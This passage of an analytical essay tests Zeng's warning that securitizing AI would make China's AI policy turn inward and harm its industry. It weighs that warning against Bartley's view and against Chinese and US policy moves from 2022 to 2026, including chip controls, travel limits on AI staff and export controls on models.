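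Zeng also finds that these authors wanted to catch up with the United States rather than overtake it. Some thought China also trailed Israel and Russia in putting military AI to practical use. In Washington, by contrast, a common view at the time was that China was winning or had already won. A few skeptics, such as Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that adopting AI in a hurry could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", but most of the others wanted China to act urgently.

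Zeng acknowledges that the articles are all public, with no secret or internal material, and that they "do not represent the Chinese military's official stance", although he thinks they offer some insight into it. He also concedes that people who write about military AI tend to believe in it. His search rule probably strengthens this bias, since an author who thought AI unimportant for war would be less likely to put both search terms in a title. Also, 50 of the articles do not mention the United States, which is a considerable number if its role is as central as he says.

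The authors' motives are a further difficulty. One of them, Wang Li, worked for China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned defense company, and wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up" in military AI. Wang may well have believed it, but the company also stood to gain if the government agreed, much as a province gained by calling a factory program an AI plan. In Vuori's terms, this is a security claim meant to put an issue on decision-makers' agenda. It was directed from specialists up to the leadership, the opposite direction from the claims Zeng described in 2021.

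In 2021 Zeng treated intellectuals as one of Beijing's audiences. By 2025 he had evidence that some of them had themselves been arguing that AI was a security issue, and that their interest was growing before the State Council issued its plan. Beijing may have been repeating a worry it had heard from its own experts, which makes it seem less likely that the government invented the worry to mobilize people. But the number of articles also grew alongside the national plan, so the government and the experts probably influenced each other.

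In his conclusion, Zeng describes a security dilemma between the United States and China. American commentators fear losing the race, Chinese specialists fear falling further behind, and both fears encourage spending on military AI that makes the other side more anxious. He warns that talk of conflict could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". His 2021 article had analyzed the securitization of AI as a way of persuading people at home. He now cites it while listing China's efforts to securitize AI and the American ban on advanced chips as two moves in the same competition between states.

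He also sees an opportunity in how closely Chinese specialists study and copy the United States. He thinks American rules on military AI, such as keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, could influence China's. This is plausible for doctrine and technical practice, where he has evidence of copying. The articles he studied are weaker evidence that China would copy restraint, since most of their authors were looking for ways to strengthen its army.

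### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In his second article of 2025, published online that November, Zeng argues that ChatGPT's success made Beijing fear for its place in the technology race and for the Party's ideology and rule. The Chinese government responded by regulating generative AI to protect stability at home while trying to advance its own technology. The success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, then alarmed Washington.

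Chinese scholars expressed both fears independently of Zeng. Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong of Huaqiao University did so in an article that CSIS, a Washington think tank, translated as *A Reshaped World?*. They saw ChatGPT as proof that competition in technology had become more urgent. They also argued that whoever sets a chatbot's algorithms and content preferences gains "discursive power", the power to shape how people talk and think. They thought the resulting "ideological penetration" would be harder to notice than earlier kinds because users get their answers in what feels like a conversation. Huang and Yao do not speak for the Politburo, but their article shows that Zeng did not impose these fears on Chinese debate.

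Outsiders noticed early that the two fears pull policy in different directions. In March 2023 a commentary in Foreign Policy predicted that Xi would have to choose between staying competitive and preventing unrest, and that censorship might leave China slightly behind. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI that April and a milder final version in July. According to CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, companies then faced cumbersome obligations, which regulators were turning into detailed technical standards. One purpose was to stop chatbots from giving politically undesirable answers.

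Beijing thus treated ChatGPT as a reason both to hurry and to be careful. The drafters of the 2017 plan had mentioned both concerns, but ChatGPT brought them into conflict in practice, because companies now had to build better chatbots and censor them at the same time. Meanwhile, the word "securitization" was coming to cover more. In *Generative AI and the future for China's diplomacy*, Manfredi-Sánchez and Morales (2024) use it for a group of problems that includes trade controls, access to data and semiconductors. These are matters between national governments, whereas the State Council used its plan to tell provinces what to prioritize.

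In 2021, Zeng treated the United States and its allies mostly as a source of tension and a possible victim of Beijing's clumsy language. The later articles use the security dilemma, in which Beijing and Washington both have fears and act on them, and this seems more realistic. But the security dilemma leaves out the speaker and audience that securitization requires, since it can arise between governments that say nothing. ChatGPT alarmed Beijing because it worked well, and American officials did not have to describe it as a weapon. DeepSeek alarmed Washington for much the same reason. Both cases count against part of Zeng's 2021 warning, which depends on the idea that a government's choice of words does much to frighten its rivals. The Third Offset is a partial exception, since Chinese strategists reacted to an announced American strategy years before they could judge its results.

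ChatGPT is also an unusual trigger for a security dilemma, because a private company launched it as a consumer product, not to make the United States safer. The term fits better once governments respond with export controls and public funding, but even then it fits only Beijing's fear of falling behind. Beijing's rules about what chatbots may say protect the Party without making the United States less safe. If the commentator in Foreign Policy was right about censorship, those rules would have slowed America's main competitor.

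## Zeng's warning against the record, 2022 to 2026

Since Zeng published his warning in 2021, Chinese AI policy has become much more concerned with security. It has also turned inward in important respects, as he feared, but mostly after Chinese companies had nearly caught up with American ones. It is less clear whether this has harmed the industry, because American restrictions and a weak economy were hurting it at the same time.

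### Security rises, but not steadily

Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) argue in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* that official documents on AI grew more cautious from about 2019, but that economic development has remained the clear priority. Xi had tied security to development in 2015, when he called security "the guarantee of development" and development "the purpose of security". Officials can use that formula to justify either more control or less, and since 2020 they have used it for both.

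Singer and Sheehan attribute the swings to how strong China's leaders feel. The leaders tighten control when they think China is ahead in technology, and relax it to let companies grow when they think China is behind. From 2020 to late 2022, many in the Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in AI, partly because its facial recognition companies led the world. Regulators halted the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group, fined Alibaba 2.8 billion dollars for monopolistic practices, and told platforms to make their recommendation algorithms promote "positive energy". Then ChatGPT appeared, economic growth fell to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. Beijing softened its draft rules on generative AI and put off a general AI law.

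Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI, titled an analysis of the softer rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", adapting a phrase common in Party circles. Zeng described this kind of security talk in 2021, in which the danger is falling behind. But he expected such talk to lead to closure, and here it accompanied lighter regulation.

Bartley sees 2022 as the point when Beijing began to coordinate AI more tightly, because local governments were not delivering what it wanted. His account could be compatible with Singer and Sheehan's, since he writes about how Beijing manages provinces and they write mostly about how it regulates companies. But his evidence is thin. He cites a July 2021 document in which the industry ministry promised "overall coordination" of new data centers, and an August 2022 document in which the science ministry and five other bodies promised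 to "systematically guide" localities in applying AI. Ministries write such sentences about industries that have nothing to do with national security. Both documents also came before the American chip controls of October 2022, so neither can be a response to them, though earlier restrictions may have played a part.

The evidence for 2025 is stronger. That January the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model about as capable as the best American ones, and Chinese leaders regained their confidence. In April, Xi told a Politburo study session that China should be self-reliant in AI and warned that the technology could bring "unprecedented risks and challenges".

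In July 2025, at a conference on urban policy, Xi criticized local governments for "reckless investment" in strategic industries, which he said led to duplication and waste. Bartley treats this as a further clampdown on local autonomy, but it also suggests how much autonomy was left. Liaoning province, for example, had set a target of a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027 in response to "AI+", a national campaign to spread AI through the economy. Singer and Sheehan compare AI+ to "a policy meme", and provinces were treating it much as they had treated the 2017 plan. Xi's complaint, at least as Bartley reports it, was about waste rather than a threat to the country.

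In its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, published in October 2025, the Party's Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in several technologies, including semiconductors. The Copenhagen School uses the same term for measures such as secrecy and emergency powers, but the Committee meant an unusually intense industrial effort. It treated AI itself mainly as a technology to spread through the economy under better rules.

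### Guarding what China has

Chip policy comes closest to the inward turn Zeng feared. In June 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) described a five-year plan for a national network of AI data centers. The network would cost about 295 billion dollars and run on 80 percent Chinese technology, squeezing out the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. The plan was only a draft, and China had a motive for buying Chinese chips besides distrust of foreign suppliers, because Washington had already barred the most powerful American ones from China.

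Most of Beijing's other measures are meant to stop Chinese technology and expertise from leaving. Some of the earliest concerned DeepSeek. According to Singer and Sheehan, by mid-2025 officials in its home province of Zhejiang were reportedly screening its investors and telling headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees had reportedly handed over their passports. In April 2026 Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based AI start-up with Chinese roots.

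In late May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was restricting foreign travel by top AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a later news report, attributes the restrictions to fears that Western companies were poaching them. New border rules followed on 15 September. The government can now stop citizens from leaving if they break technology trade rules in a way that endangers "industrial or technological security", according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration said the rules were not aimed at ordinary travelers.

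Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to go abroad, even for short trips. 黃 (2026) notes in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of that report, that this was not a blanket ban and that the number of families covered was unclear. The reports about individual companies and families rely on unnamed sources, but the border rules are public.

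Beijing has also considered restricting the models themselves. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreign access. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), these would cover overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but would not stop foreigners from using models through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on its developer's servers.

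The government has not stopped companies from publishing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Six days after it proposed the controls, an account affiliated with state media announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another AI company, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes this as a way for Beijing to oversee technology transfers while foreigners keep using Chinese AI services. Companies that must register before publishing are less free than before, but the system is still far from closed.

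Xi also presented China as open to cooperation. On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he called for "a consensus-based global governance framework" and for measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI. Both quotations appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American institute concerned with extreme AI risks, that collected signs that Beijing would cooperate. Xi spoke less than two weeks after the reports of talks on limiting foreign access, but such limits are compatible with cooperation, because his government can want a say in global rules and foreign customers for Chinese companies while deciding who gets the underlying technology.

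In 2017 Beijing mainly feared that China had too little AI. By 2026 it also feared that foreign employers, buyers and rivals would take what China had. This fits Singer and Sheehan's cycle, in which Beijing tightens control after it grows confident, better than Zeng's chain, because security talk was already common in the years before DeepSeek's success, when Beijing was loosening its rules.

The Straits Times links the July talks partly to Chinese worries about powerful American models such as Anthropic's Mythos. China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026) notes that the Chinese and American governments now both treat the most advanced AI as a national asset that needs controls.

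### Money, chips and models

Chinese start-ups attracted 48 percent of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, up from 11 percent the year before, according to Singer and Sheehan. In the first quarter of 2025, just as DeepSeek became famous, venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups was almost 50 percent lower than a year earlier. Singer and Sheehan attribute investors' caution to slow growth, regulatory scrutiny and geopolitical uncertainty. The US Treasury had also restricted American investment in Chinese technology. Beijing's own security policy is at most part of this explanation.

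State-owned companies and local governments replaced some of the missing private money, and large technology companies later spent heavily. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba's capital spending rose 60 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to 50.5 billion yuan (about 7.6 billion dollars). Its revenue from AI cloud and computing services grew 53 percent. The fall in start-up funding in 2025 may have hurt founders, but it did not leave the whole industry short of money.

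Chips have been a bigger problem. The American controls of October 2022 had only a modest effect at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that the rules allowed. By mid-2025 a shortage of high-end chips may have been delaying DeepSeek's next model. Chinese companies also rented time on advanced chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that such rentals could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

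Washington acted against these rentals on 16 November 2026. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) describes a new rule, due to take effect after 90 days, that requires licenses for advanced chips sent to overseas data centers serving Chinese companies. On 12 November, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) had reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent foreign capacity before Washington could act. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models.

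Chinese models have nevertheless improved quickly. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Anthropic already had stronger models awaiting release. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at only six to nine months, though others doubted that China had the chips or data to compete at the very top.

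By late November, Chinese labs were "creeping ever closer" to their American rivals, according to an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), but the new restrictions could slow them. An industry this close to its rivals is hard to describe as badly damaged. It might still have done better under a different policy, and the goal Beijing set in 2017 was to lead the world by 2030.

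### Bartley's case for success

Bartley builds on Zeng's work but comes to a very different conclusion, that securitization is "proving effective". He argues that local competition for AI projects worked as long as China could buy what it needed abroad. When the United States restricted those supplies, companies and local subsidies could not replace them. Beijing therefore took direct control of the technologies it considered strategic, including semiconductors, advanced computing and AI. It pressed companies and research institutes to follow its priorities, while local competition continued in sectors where growth and market incentives mattered most. In Bartley's view, neither fragmented authoritarianism nor a single, coherent planner describes this mixture.

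Bartley's description of the mixture is plausible, but he offers little evidence that it has worked. His main figures are for chips, and they show a failure. Beijing wanted China to be 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2025, but estimates from 2024 put the figure at 30 percent and the investment shortfall at 1 trillion dollars. Bartley could reply that these results came from the old, decentralized approach and were the reason for changing it, but he gives no evidence of better results after the change.

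News from late 2026 gives Zeng's warning some support. Alibaba's chief executive called its new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China, and Lau said the domestic chip industry was progressing "very fast". But James Chai, a researcher in Singapore, told Chan that Chinese AI companies were still "heavily dependent" on Nvidia's best chips. After several years of central direction, China still needs the foreign supplies that the policy was supposed to replace.

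DeepSeek looks like a better example of success, but Bartley does not mention it, although he published his article eight months after R1. It would not have helped his argument much, because officials can hardly have directed the company's success if they had not noticed it. DeepSeek was a small, little-known company connected to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, and its success apparently surprised China's leaders. The investor screening and the travel limits came afterwards.

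Security talk may have helped DeepSeek succeed by persuading regulators to leave AI companies alone. The company grew up while Beijing was relaxing its rules, partly out of fear that China was falling behind. Zeng did not expect security talk to have this effect, and it also differs from Bartley's explanation, which credits central control.

Zeng also uses "securitization" to mean persuasion, while Bartley uses it to mean something closer to direct command. The results of central control, good or bad, would therefore not show whether security talk had persuaded anyone.

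### Separating Beijing's costs from Washington's

To measure the harm from Beijing's policy, a researcher would need to compare China with a similar country that faced the same American restrictions but treated AI as ordinary business, and no such country exists. Beijing and Washington have also both restricted chips, money and people.

Talent is a good example. CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) lists visa restrictions, security reviews and travel scrutiny among the reasons AI specialists find it harder to decide where to live and work. An analyst it quotes expects elite researchers and founders to keep moving between countries, but students and mid-career engineers to move less. Much of the loss would be practical knowledge that people seldom write down. The United States and China both contribute to this, and the loss is the same whichever country keeps an engineer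 at home.

American controls can also advance Beijing's goals. Chinese analysts and industry leaders expect the November 2026 rule to speed up the move to domestic chips. Companies would lose computing power now, as Lau complained, but Chinese chipmakers would gain customers. It is therefore hard to say whether the controls will hurt the industry over ten years, let alone how much of any harm Beijing caused.

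If Beijing's security talk helped provoke the American controls, as Zeng's feedback argument suggests, Beijing is partly to blame for the harm they caused. Bartley provides some support for this. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended using "choke points" to slow China, and Bartley presents the recommendation as a response to China's growing capabilities and its ambition to lead in AI.

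However, the United States had blocked Intel and other chipmakers from selling high-end chips to Chinese supercomputing labs in 2015, as Qiao-Franco and van Beek point out. That was two years before the State Council issued its AI plan. The rule of November 2026 followed a scandal in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with a woman whom American officials reportedly suspected of spying for China. Beijing denies that she was a spy. The rule also closed a route through which Chinese companies were training better models. Beijing's way of talking about AI doesn't seem to have made much difference in either case.

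The feedback argument could also make Zeng's warning impossible to refute, if every foreign restriction counts as a result of Chinese security talk. A fairer test would examine the reasons American officials gave. The argument has some support where they cited Beijing's declared ambitions, but much less where they cited what Chinese companies or the Chinese army could do with the chips.

The blocked sale of Manus shows the harm from Beijing's own policy more clearly, because Beijing itself stopped Meta from buying the company. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's September report, puts the price at 2 billion dollars and adds that Beijing then moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies. Bloomberg concluded that ambitious specialists may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. If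 many leave before they become important enough for Beijing to restrict, the travel controls will have driven away the people they were meant to keep, much as Zeng feared. This is still only a forecast, since the reports describe the restrictions but not a wave of departures.
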